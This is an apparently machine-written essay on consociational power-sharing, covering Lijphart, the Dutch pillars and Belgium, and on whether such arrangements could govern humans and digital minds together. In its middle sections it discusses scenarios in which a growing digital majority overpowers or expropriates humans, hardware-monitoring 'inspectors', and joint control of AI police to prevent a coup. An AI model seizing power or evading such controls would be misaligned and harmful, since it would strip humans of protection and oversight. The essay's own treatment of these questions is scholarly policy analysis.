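# Consociational power-sharing and group autonomy for human and digital populations

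## How power-sharing between groups works

Consociational power-sharing is a way of governing a divided society in which each of the main groups has a share of government office, a veto over decisions that affect its vital interests, and control of some of its own affairs. Political scientists developed the theory in the 1960s, largely from small European democracies such as the Netherlands and Switzerland, and peace negotiators have since built versions of it into settlements in places such as Northern Ireland and Burundi. The groups in all these cases are human communities defined by language, religion or ethnicity. If digital minds gained political standing and came to outnumber humans, could the same arrangement protect both populations?

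A digital mind is a computer system, whether an AI or a software emulation of a brain, that may have interests or a claim to political standing. Whether any exist is an open question. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) required a capacity for subjective experience when they surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2050. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, looks instead for observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and describes digital minds as "for now, largely hypothetical", though billions are possible by 2050. The first, broader definition suits a political question better, because a legislature would probably have to decide which systems to give seats to before anyone knew which were conscious.

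Nobody seems to have published a design that applies the whole consociational scheme to digital minds. The closest work, *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), borrows the idea to argue that AI systems must answer to the human communities they govern, which is a different problem. Any application to digital minds must therefore extrapolate from the human cases, and it depends on why the scheme works for humans when it does.

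### West Africa and the Netherlands

The economist Arthur Lewis was the first modern scholar to set out the scheme. He advised several West African governments between 1953 and 1965 and saw their new democracies break down. In *Politics in West Africa* (1965), he blamed the majority-rule institutions that these ethnically divided countries had inherited from Europe. He recommended broad coalition governments, proportional representation (elections that give each party seats in line with its votes) and autonomy for ethnic groups. Because Lewis cited no country that already worked this way, the political scientist Arend Lijphart, in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002), credits him with inventing the model. Lijphart writes that he and a few colleagues discovered it a little later in places that had been practising it for decades.

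Lijphart's own case was his native Netherlands. For about fifty years from 1917, Dutch Catholics, Calvinists, socialists and, more loosely, liberals lived in separate *zuilen*, or pillars. A Catholic family would typically send its children to a Catholic school, listen to the Catholic broadcaster, read a Catholic newspaper and vote for the Catholic party. Dutch democracy was calm, although political scientists of the time expected such a society to be unstable, because the same divisions ran through every part of life and gave few people a reason to moderate their demands. In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968), Lijphart argued that it stayed calm because the pillars' leaders bargained with one another while their followers stayed apart. The leaders' founding bargain, in 1917, gave religious schools public money on equal terms with state schools, gave all men the vote and introduced proportional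 representation.

In a 1969 article, Lijphart called this pattern consociational democracy and defined it as "government by elite cartel", designed to make a fragmented democracy stable. *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart 1998) traces the word to the German theorist Althusius, who used the Latin *consociatio* in 1603. The word was attractive because nobody used it any more, so readers had no preconceptions about it. In his 1977 book *Democracy in Plural Societies*, Lijphart went from explaining a few European countries to recommending consociational democracy for divided societies in general.

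Lijphart thinks the bargain did not depend on anything peculiar to Dutch or Swiss culture, because leaders elsewhere kept reinventing it, including in Lebanon in 1943, Austria in 1945, Colombia in 1958 and Cyprus in 1960. The Colombian negotiators knew nothing of the Dutch or Lebanese precedents. Most of these leaders acted under great tension, with violence possible or already under way, and he concludes that power-sharing was the rational choice in those circumstances. This is decent evidence that power-sharing appeals to frightened leaders in many cultures, but much weaker evidence that it lasts, since Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, list Lebanon and Cyprus among the cases that failed to bring long-term stability. These cases also suggest that a bargain between humans and digital minds would need some equivalent of that fear on both sides.

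### Majority rule when nobody changes sides

Suppose a country has three communities, the Uplanders (50 percent of the population), the Coasters (30 percent) and the Islanders (20 percent). Each has its own language, schools and party, and nearly everyone votes for their own community's party. Lijphart calls each of the groups that are to share power a segment.

If the three live mixed together and each district elects one member by simple plurality, every district splits roughly 50–30–20 and the Upland party wins every seat. Proportional representation does better, giving the parties 50, 30 and 20 seats in a parliament of 100. But a government still needs 51 votes, so the Uplanders must be part of any majority, and they need only one of the other parties to form one. They will probably choose the Islanders, who can demand fewer ministries because they have fewer seats. The Coasters, with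 30 percent of the vote, go into opposition. The same thing happens at the next election, because there are no floating voters to win over. Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, quotes Lijphart's description of an election in such a society as "a segmental census". If the Uplanders grow from 50 percent to 51, they can govern without a partner.

The Coasters are then a persistent minority, a group that others repeatedly outvote on the questions it cares about most. *The Consensus Model of Democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) adopts Lewis's argument that this is undemocratic. Lewis held that democracy primarily means that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to take part in making it, directly or through representatives, and only secondarily that the will of the majority prevails. Shutting the losers out of government altogether violates the primary meaning.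 Majority rule is easier to defend where today's losers may win next time, as they usually do in Britain or New Zealand, or where the winning party is close enough to them in outlook to serve their interests tolerably well. Neither condition holds in the three-segment country.

There is little dispute about the problem. Horowitz (2014), the best-known critic of consociational theory, agrees in *Ethnic Power-Sharing and Democracy* that ordinary majority rule in severely divided societies usually ends in one ethnic group dominating the rest, but he disagrees about the solution. Sisk makes the same two criticisms of simple majority rule, permanent exclusion and the shortage of floating voters.

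The political scientist Ian Lustick argued in 1979 that a divided society can also be stable without sharing power if one group firmly controls the others. Lijphart accepted the point but doubted that control is democratic or that it lasts. In Northern Ireland, the Protestant majority kept the peace this way for four decades, until civil conflict broke out in the late 1960s. Control matters for digital minds because humans own the hardware, so relations between the two groups would start roughly this way. A much larger digital population might one day be able to control humans instead.

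### The four devices

Lijphart's remedy has four parts. The definitions below follow Knappskog (2001), in *Consociationalism*, and Butenschøn, who both draw on the 1977 book.

In a **grand coalition**, the leaders of all significant segments govern together. In the invented country, a cabinet of ten might have five Upland, three Coaster and two Islander ministers. No group is in permanent opposition, and the Coasters hear about a plan to move the port before parliament votes on it. A shared cabinet is only one way to do this. As Butenschøn points out, the Dutch pillars never all sat in one cabinet. Their parties governed in shifting coalitions that were usually larger than they had to be. They also met in bodies such as the Social and Economic Council, so a party out of office still had some influence over policy.

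**Mutual veto.** Two Islander ministers out of ten can speak, but the other eight can outvote them. A mutual veto lets each segment block any important decision it opposes. If the Uplanders and Coasters agree to make their two languages the only official ones, the Islanders can stop them. The veto may rest on custom or on the constitution, and it may take the form of a special majority. Amendments to the Swiss constitution, for example, need a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters, and Lijphart notes that small cantons with less than 20 percent of the population can therefore block one.

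**Proportionality.** The segments divide seats, civil service posts and public money according to their size. Of every thousand police recruits, 500 are Uplanders, 300 Coasters and 200 Islanders. Constitution-makers sometimes go further and give unequal groups equal shares, a rule called parity. Knappskog treats parity as an extension of proportionality that is most useful where there are only two segments. Parity gives votes unequal weight, and the inequality grows with the difference in group size. If each of the three segments held a third of the seats, one Islander's vote would weigh as much as two and a half Uplanders' votes. Proportionality also cannot settle a yes-or-no question such as whether to join a military alliance. Leaders get around that by bundling several such questions into one package, usually in private, so that each side wins something.

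Under **segmental autonomy**, each segment runs the matters that concern it alone. The Islanders control their own schools, with a fifth of the education budget, and no Upland minister can rewrite their history syllabus. Autonomy leaves the three segments with less to agree on, which makes the grand coalition easier to hold together and gives them fewer occasions to use a veto. Each segment needs an organisation capable of running its own affairs. Autonomy also keeps people apart, and critics have long worried that separate schools and parties preserve the divisions that made power-sharing necessary.

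The veto is the device most likely to stop the others from working. In the 1977 book, Lijphart conceded that it could bring indecision and even deadlock, but he expected leaders to use it sparingly. A party that blocks the Uplanders' railway to extract a favour can expect the Uplanders to block its harbour next month. Ministers who know that a veto exists will also tend to drop the offending clause when drafting a bill, so the veto can have its effect without being used. And a complete deadlock would return everyone to the conflict that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

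These are good reasons, but they assume that deadlock hurts all segments about equally. A segment that is content with current law loses little by blocking every change, and one that expects to be stronger in ten years can wait. Another problem is who decides whether an interest is vital. If each segment decides for itself, a segment with 20 percent of the population can block anything. If a court or a parliamentary majority decides, the veto protects a segment only to the extent that the court or majority is impartial.

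Power-sharing depends heavily on a few leaders. In *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart describe consociationalism as essentially power-sharing between political elites. The Islander leader has to compromise with the Uplanders and then persuade the Islanders that the compromise was worth having. If the Islanders refuse to accept it, the four devices do not help.

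### Conditions that favour it

Lijphart never claimed that the devices would work everywhere. He revised his list of favourable conditions several times, to the amusement of his critics, and settled on nine in *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985). In Knappskog's listing they are:

1. No segment is a majority.
2. The segments are of equal size.
3. There are few segments, because bargaining gets harder as the number of parties to it rises. Three or four is about right.
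4. The population is small, so that leaders tend to know one another and have fewer decisions to make.
5. There is an external threat that all the segments see as a danger.
6. Some loyalty to the country as a whole overarches the loyalties to segments.
7. The segments are roughly equal in social and economic terms.
8. Each segment is geographically concentrated.
9. Leaders have a tradition of settling things by compromise.

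Lijphart treats these factors as helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient, and how well they predict success is disputed. Since 1990 he has singled out the absence of a majority segment and rough socio-economic equality as the most important, and he was still focusing on these two in 2018.

The first condition, that no segment is a majority, matters because a majority can govern without the others. In the invented country, the Uplanders need another segment's support while they are 50 percent. If they were 60 percent, sharing power would mean continually giving up control they could take by calling a vote, and their leaders would face rivals promising to take it. The smaller segments would know this and trust the arrangement less. With several segments, none of them a majority, each can expect to need the others at some point. Two segments are harder to balance than three, because one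 is a majority unless they are exactly equal. Humans and digital minds, taken as two blocs, would fail this condition whichever was larger.

Economic equality between segments matters because it keeps money the easiest thing to compromise over. Leaders can split a budget, but not a religious doctrine or an official language. If Coasters earn on average twice as much as Islanders, however, every tax and pension moves money from one segment to the other, and the budget becomes another dispute about identity. A smaller group's wealth can also offset a larger group's numbers, but this can make each group fear the other. Knappskog cites Lijphart's observation that French-speaking Belgians feared the greater numbers of the Dutch-speakers, who in turn feared and resented the French-speakers' economic and cultural dominance. Something similar could happen between a human minority that owned most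 of the property and a digital majority that did most of the work.

In a 2002 footnote, Lijphart wrote that after watching a debate in New Zealand about Maori rights, he was tempted to add a tenth condition: that no segment claims special rights as the country's original people. He thought such claims, which also arise in Malaysia and Fiji, make a consociational settlement much harder. In a settlement with digital populations, humans would have an unusually strong claim of this kind and would very likely make it.

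The list barely covers what the segments disagree about, which some of Lijphart's critics consider the larger question. According to Butenschøn, the political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1975 that segments divided by class or religion disagree about how to run their common country, and leaders can bargain over that. Segments divided by ethnicity may disagree about whether to have a common country at all, and one side may not want any solution within the existing state. Similarly, Lijphart later found that the Netherlands and Austria, divided by religion and ideology, largely outgrew power-sharing after the 1960s, whereas Belgium and Switzerland, divided by language, kept it. The difference between human and digital minds seems more lasting than either kind of division.

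### Where autonomy applies, and who holds the shares

Autonomy can attach to a place or to a person. If nearly all the Islanders live on the islands, it is simplest to give the islands a regional government, which rules everyone who lives there, including any Coasters. This is territorial autonomy, and federalism is its usual form. If the Islanders are scattered through the cities, a regional government doesn't help them. Personal autonomy follows the members of a segment wherever they live. For example, an Islander council runs Islander schools in every town, alongside other groups' schools. The Dutch pillars worked like this. Belgium has both kinds of autonomy, with three regions defined by geography and three communities defined by language. This is mainly because Brussels is a largely French-speaking city surrounded by Dutch-speaking Flanders. Knappskog notes that even in Belgium, the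 personal principle applies only inside Brussels.

Territorial autonomy requires a boundary on a map, which creates new minorities among the people who end up on the wrong side of it. Under personal autonomy, someone must instead apply a rule about who is a member of the group.

Consociations also differ in how they allocate shares of power. A corporate consociation names the entitled groups in its rules. The Belgian constitution, for example, requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, whatever the election result. A liberal consociation shares power among whichever groups win votes. In Switzerland, the main parties have by custom divided the seven seats of the national executive according to their strength. The ratio was 2:2:2:1 from 1959, and when the Swiss People's Party became the largest party in 2003, it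 gained a second seat from the Christian Democrats. Lijphart (2004), in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, accepted either approach, advising constitution-writers to prescribe cabinet shares "in ethnic or partisan terms".

Corporate and liberal rules work differently when groups change size. A corporate rule protects a shrinking group by keeping its seats fixed, but it becomes harder to defend with each census and leaves out anyone who belongs to no named group. A liberal rule stays fair to current voters, but it lets a shrinking group's share fall with its vote, without anyone having to decide how fast.

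Both rules require knowing who belongs to which segment, and proportionality also requires knowing how many members each segment has. Lijphart's test for a completely divided society includes being able to identify the segments exactly and state the size of each. This is difficult but familiar work for religious or linguistic groups, but with digital minds it is also uncertain what to count as one member. Shiller describes one AI model, running on one cluster of chips, that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller chooses to count the friends that users see, which gives a hundred, whereas counting models or clusters would give one.

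## Proposals for humans and digital minds in one polity or two

Whether Shiller's hundred virtual friends are one digital mind or a hundred starts to matter politically once digital minds can vote. Humans are easy to count because nobody can become two people before an election, but *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) describes AI systems that could split into any number of copies, merge again, or restore themselves from an old backup. Suppose one system splits into a million copies on the morning of an election and merges back that evening. It should have a million votes if each copy is a person, and one vote if it is a single person throughout. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer, so they think "one person, one vote" cannot simply carry over to digital minds.

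They also have a more basic worry, about power. They start from John Rawls's account of citizenship, in which a person, for political purposes, is anyone who has a sense of justice and a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life, which they can act on and revise). They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything, though they think no current system has them. But Rawls also held that people have reason to accept principles of justice only when they share a territory, resources are moderately scarce, and nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. These conditions might not hold for an artificial person that copies itself easily, never ages and needs electricity rather than food. It could be capable of fairness and still have no selfish reason to agree to fair terms. The leaders Lijphart described had such a reason, because they feared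 what would happen without a bargain. That motive has usually produced power-sharing, and it disappears if the parties are no longer roughly equal in power.

### From cheap copying to a digital majority

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the fullest argument that equal citizenship would go badly for humans. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a software mind exactly. As long as a new mind earns more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to make another, so a digital population could grow as much in part of one human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Competition among these workers then pushes wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on.

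A universal basic income is a common proposal for humans whom AI has put out of work. Suppose that a country of 10 million people raises $240 billion a year and pays everyone $24,000, and that a digital mind costs $60 a year to run. If 90 million digital minds qualify on equal terms, everyone gets $2,400, which is 40 times what a digital mind costs to run but well below subsistence for a human. Creating more minds also remains profitable until there are 4 billion claimants and the stipend has fallen to $60. Allocating the money by how much benefit it produces would be even worse for humans. The $66 that supports a human for a day would run a digital mind for more than a year, so a government that spent each dollar where it sustained life the longest would spend almost nothing on humans.

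The figures are invented, but Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion in general terms. That conclusion depends on the population growing faster than the tax base. If each new mind paid more in tax than it drew in benefits, the stipend could rise, but minds on subsistence wages would have little income to tax.

In a democracy, a digital supermajority would control property law as well as the budget. Humans who own land or shares might not need a stipend, but they would still depend on that majority to protect their wealth.

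Three principles that most liberals accept are enough to create this problem: equal access to public benefits, political equality and the freedom to reproduce. The problem arises even without the utilitarian view that resources should go wherever they produce the most welfare. At least one of the three principles has to be limited or abandoned. Shulman and Bostrom consider openly defending a human privilege on the ground that communities may favour their own members, as states favour citizens over poorer foreigners. They are uneasy about this because people have defended racial supremacy in similar terms. The argument also might not exclude digital minds, since an AI assistant that has worked with a family for years is arguably more a part of their community than a stranger on another continent.

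### How many, and how soon

The problem's urgency depends on the population ratio k, the number of digital minds divided by the number of humans. The two main attempts to forecast the growth of digital minds give very different impressions.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people working in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. Most of the other respondents were philosophers or other academics. The median respondent gave digital minds a 73 percent chance of ever being created, with a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds (their capacity to be benefited or harmed) to match that of a given number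 of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

If each digital mind counts for about as much as a human, a trillion of them means a k of more than 100. The respondents' main reason for expecting fast growth was that whoever can afford to train the first digital mind will have enough computing power to run a great many copies. A minority expected much slower growth. The mean estimate for reaching a trillion was almost 500 years, excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

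Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated the number of individual digital minds in two ways. Shiller first listed possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists, game characters and office workers, and estimated the market and adoption rate for each. This gave a median of about 250 million digital minds in 2035 and 870 million in 2045, or roughly one for every eleven humans. These figures are extremely uncertain, and the top of the 95 percent range for 2045 is 63 billion. Shiller also projected the world's stock of AI chips, assumed that a small fraction of their capacity (0.01 or 0.1 percent) goes to digital minds, and divided that capacity by the computing power one mind needs. The more optimistic version of this estimate reaches 284 billion by 2050, about thirty for every human.

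Most of the gap between the survey and the median projection probably comes from assumptions about demand. Shiller assumes that people build digital minds to serve existing human needs, which are limited: one person can use only so many therapists, for example. That seems sensible for the next decade, but it leaves out minds that copy themselves for their own purposes, the case that worries Shulman and Bostrom. Shiller also wrote in late 2025 and did not try to model how artificial general intelligence might change the projections. By mid-century k could plausibly be well below one or well above a hundred, so designing a constitution for a single value of k would be risky.

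Digital minds also differ in ways that a headcount doesn't capture. Shiller estimates that a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week. Simulated people and role-play partners may be the most numerous kinds, but many would exist only briefly or from time to time. When Shiller weights each kind by its running time and by a score for traits such as stable goals and intelligence, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median projection. A parliament that gave digital minds proportional seats would have to choose between these ways of counting, and the choice could decide who controlled the digital seats.

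### Fewer votes or fewer copies

Shulman and Bostrom test any special rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit this, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. They might make parents post a bond large enough to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. If such limits would be acceptable for these humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

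They apply the same logic to elections. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop rich candidates from winning by making the most voting clones. One way is to have the creator share a single vote with the copies, so that if a citizen made 999 duplicates, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. Copying before an election would then gain no extra votes. Officials would only need to know who descends from whom, and would not have to decide whether the copies are one person or many.

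This is a clever solution to the problem in *Artificial Persons*, but Shulman and Bostrom mention it only as an example, and it has gaps. It does not cover new minds that a company trains from scratch, and a slightly altered copy might pass as a new mind. Someone must also decide how many votes to give the founding lineages. If digital minds could multiply only by copying, that decision would fix the digital segment's total vote indefinitely, much as a corporate consociation fixes a group's seats. After twenty years of separate lives, the thousand copies may also agree on very little, yet each will still have a thousandth of a vote, while a human's adult child has a full vote.

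Two principles limit how far such special treatment can go. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence, such as by copying rather than birth. These principles rule out treating a digital mind as inferior merely because it is a machine or a copy. Laws for humans and digital minds can still differ, because digital minds can differ from humans in ways that matter, including how fast they reproduce.

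In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later and tentative list of theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) qualify the two principles further. They note that two identical minds could differ in moral status, since on some theories status depends partly on relationships, and that a workable political settlement might need to narrow the principles. In their view, once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds. They suggest that copies made illegally might get less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them. This could deter illegal copying, but it penalises the copy for something its creator did.

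Limits on copying also need enforcement, and an illegal population of digital minds could fit inside a privately owned computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want society to be able to monitor any hardware that could run them. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with open source code that examines everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and then erases its memory of the inspection. Whoever controlled the inspectors would have a great deal of power over the digital population, so humans and digital minds would both want a say in appointing them.

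### Guaranteeing a share

Control of resources may matter more to humans than votes do. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. The third is almost ideal for someone who wants to maximise total welfare. They think ordinary humans might also find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because a digital economy could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. Before anyone knows which side will prevail, both have reason to prefer this split to an all-or-nothing gamble.

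A settlement that gave humans 0.01 percent of the economy at the start would ruin them, because the economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before that share equalled everything humans produce now. The human share would have to start high and fall as the economy grew, on a schedule written decades in advance. Bostrom and Shulman later mention much larger shares, such as 10 percent of accessible natural resources and wealth for the existing human population, though they consider the case for that weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone an extremely good life.

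Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that describing a good split is easier than keeping one side from overpowering the other afterwards. This is a commitment problem because a party that is gaining power cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain later, when it could get more by breaking it. A digital majority would need some reason not to take the last 0.01 percent left to humans if it could.

### A majority designed to keep the bargain

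Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold human protections, and design their successors to want the same. Humans could be outvoted on any issue but would still be safe, because most voters would want to protect them. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the support that societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family.

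Shulman and Bostrom are not sure that it is permissible to engineer a digital mind's consent. Most people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to make the child obedient, even if the child grew up content. But Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Parents can leave a child's natural default alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they might as well choose ones with good consequences. Implanted obedience might also conflict with a child's other inclinations, whereas a digital mind's respect for humans could perhaps be a small addition that caused no inner conflict.

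Neither point fully settles the matter, and the later *Propositions* are more cautious. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered the consent, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into a vast exploited underclass. They also advise against creating minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist, since a designer could make a wretched mind feel that way.

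Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, press the objection much harder. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals fit human values. Bradley and Saad imagine a company aligning Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with standard safety techniques such as confinement, surveillance and modification of her goals. If Emma merits moral consideration, they argue, this process could easily wrong her in ways most people would readily recognise. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone has worked out how to do it acceptably, though they do not think ethical alignment is impossible.

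The plan also has a political weakness, because anyone who can build voters loyal to humanity can build voters loyal to a company, a party or a government. The restrictions on mass-produced voters would need an exception for approved voters, and whoever set the criteria for approval would decide elections. Humans would also have no veto, which they would hardly need while the loyalty held but would need badly if it drifted over many generations of redesign.

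### Treaties that AI enforces

Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Because digital minds can be copied exactly, a treaty bot could in principle stay committed to minority rights after everyone who signed the agreement was gone. It could also judge whether someone had broken the spirit of a complicated bargain, even though that spirit is hard to spell out in an ordinary contract. For many purposes it would need to be at least as capable as a human.

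Humans would benefit from such stability because digital politics may move very fast. If digital minds think a thousand times faster than humans, one human lifetime covers about 80,000 years of their experience. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often per year of digital experience as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them.

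Mistrustful parties could build a treaty bot together and make it transparent to both. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could build it and the more sophisticated side could inspect it, but this fails if the less sophisticated side can't build a good enough one. Humans would probably end up as the less sophisticated side, and both methods would get worse for them as the gap widened.

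That is a reason for humans to make such a treaty early, but they would then be writing permanent terms while they held most of the power and few digital minds existed to negotiate. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, and they note that the same technology could enforce tyranny just as reliably. Treaty bots are also better at enforcing a deal than at producing one. Some negotiations fail because each side hopes to gain by threatening to walk away, and reliable enforcement does not necessarily fix that.

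They make one proposal closer to ordinary power-sharing, which is that several stakeholders in society should jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI police or army, so that no single group can use it for a coup. They do not say whether digital minds should be among those stakeholders.

### Separate jurisdictions

All of these remedies keep humans and digital minds in one political system. Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the expert survey, has sketched an alternative in which each population governs itself. For example, humans might keep Earth and digital minds might have the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade in human territory under some restrictions, but could not vote there. Humans could still own AI systems that lack moral standing or do not want independence.

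Separation avoids much of the trouble with voting. A digital mind gains no seats in a human parliament by copying itself, so nobody has to agree on k before an election. Humans would instead rely on digital minds to respect a border. Caviola compares this to the United States, which could invade Canada but does not, partly out of respect for sovereignty.

Caviola also raises a serious objection, using the analogy of a peaceful small state that uses up its vast natural resources at a cost of trillions of dollars per person while people elsewhere die of poverty. Some would think it right to pressure that state, or even to take some of its resources. Digital minds could come to see Earth in the same way, even if they shared our values and were not hostile, because the resources supporting one human could support a great many of them.

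The division could also make itself harder to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in outer space, and that a society with access to them could soon dwarf a society without access and leave it powerless in a conflict. A treaty that gave digital minds everything beyond Earth would give them that advantage. And as long as most data centres are on Earth, many digital minds would live and work in human territory without a vote, so the question of their rights there would soon return.

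Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons should form one polity or two. The two groups might share a constitution, or they might have separate ones and relate under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his principles for relations between societies. In the case of separate constitutions, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt into the artificial persons' constitution and vice versa, which would presumably matter to people who had uploaded their minds.

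*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes closest to a federal design. It adapts James Madison's checks and balances to divide power among AI, people, states and enterprises. One of its tools lets local communities veto AI deployment in their area.

Few of these ideas amount to one of Lijphart's four devices.

| Proposal | Nearest consociational device |
|---|---|
| Copies share their creator's vote | Proportionality, with lineages as the unit instead of individuals |
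| Limits on reproduction | None, though they would slow changes in the segments' sizes |
| A guaranteed share of resources for humans | A fixed share in place of a proportional one |
| A digital majority designed to protect humans | None; the majority's goodwill replaces a veto |
| AI-enforced treaties | None, but they could enforce any of the four |
| Joint control of AI police and armies | A grand coalition for one field of government |
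| Separate jurisdictions | Segmental autonomy in its territorial form |
| Local refusal of AI deployment | A veto for human communities |

The most obvious omissions from these proposals are a shared cabinet and a veto for each side. No serious author seems to have worked out a parliament with one chamber for humans and another for digital minds, or a federation of a human state and a digital one. This may be because most of these writers are asking what would be fair or safe, and have not yet drafted a constitution.

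### Personhood in current law

Digital minds could not take part in any of these arrangements in their own right today. In the United States, AI systems have no legal personhood, the status that lets humans and corporations hold rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), lawmakers in 12 states had introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI systems from gaining personhood, and four states had enacted such bills by September 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024, and more recently Tennessee. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would declare AI systems non-sentient by law.

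The sponsors of the early bills were mostly reacting to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other natural features, and added AI to a list of excluded categories. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all use the same 11 categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* traces the more recent bills to religious belief, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their AI systems for harms, and reports almost no organised opposition.

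Europe has moved away from legal personality for AI without a similar series of bans. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic personality" for AI, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that more recent official documents, from Europe and elsewhere, warn against treating AI as human. Public opinion may change more slowly. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from basic harms within ten years of their creation, but only limited support for full civil rights.

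The state bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Over the longer term, they could prevent a digital segment from owning property, signing contracts and answering for harms, as well as from voting. Corporations can do the first three without having a vote, and a digital segment would need at least those powers to run its own affairs. Commentators in AI Frontiers acknowledge that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters, but they prefer a narrow ban on AI voting to a ban on every kind of legal status.

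They also point out that the bans do not address whether AI agents may run a corporation, which is already a legal person. If courts allowed this, a group of digital minds might first gain some control over its own affairs as a company that could own property and make contracts but had no political rights.

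## Belgium: two large language groups and a very small third

The proposals for digital minds leave out a shared cabinet and a veto for each side. Belgium has had versions of both since 1970. Its two main language groups make up roughly 60 and 40 percent of the population, and a third, the German-speakers, makes up less than one percent. The constitution is very generous to the smaller of the two main groups but much less generous to the German-speakers.

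About 58 percent of Belgium's 11.8 million people live in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north. Another 31 percent live in Wallonia, the mostly French-speaking south, and 11 percent live in Brussels, which is officially bilingual although most of its residents speak French. The German-speakers, about 80,000 people, live in nine municipalities in the east of Wallonia that Belgium took from Germany after the First World War. These figures count residents by area. Belgium has no current official count of how many people speak each language, because the state last asked in 1947.

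### Why Belgium stopped counting speakers

When Belgium became independent in 1830, its government, courts and universities worked in French, although most of the population spoke Dutch dialects. Dutch gained equal status slowly, through language laws that *Making Power-Sharing Work* (Schneckener, 2000) traces from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s. Knappskog cites the historian Val Lorwin, who described the result as two oppressed minorities, the Walloons and the people of Brussels, and an oppressed majority, the Flemings.

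A law of 1932 tied each municipality's official language to the census. If 30 percent of residents reported speaking the other language, the municipality had to offer them services in that language, and if the majority language changed, the language of administration changed too. Around Brussels, nearly all the changes were towards French, as French-speaking families moved to the suburbs and many Dutch-speakers switched to French to improve their prospects. As a result of the 1947 census, three more municipalities became part of bilingual Brussels and four others had to offer services in French. The results were so sensitive that the government withheld them until 1954.

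Flemish politicians objected that the census had turned into a referendum, in which people named the language they wanted their town to use. When the next census was due, many Flemish mayors refused to hand out forms with language questions. Parliament dropped the questions in 1961 and fixed the language border by law in 1962. Article 4 of the constitution, as translated in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, now places every municipality in exactly one of four language regions: Dutch, French, German, or bilingual Brussels. Moving the border requires the consent of both large language groups.

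The fixed border protects Flanders against a gradual shift to French. If a thousand French-speaking families move to a Flemish suburb, the town hall still works in Dutch. (Lebanon also stopped counting its groups, but did so to protect shares of office.) The border disadvantaged French-speakers who already lived on the Flemish side or moved there later, since they could become a local majority without gaining control over the language of local government. Six municipalities around Brussels got special French-language services as a compromise, and politicians have argued about them ever since.

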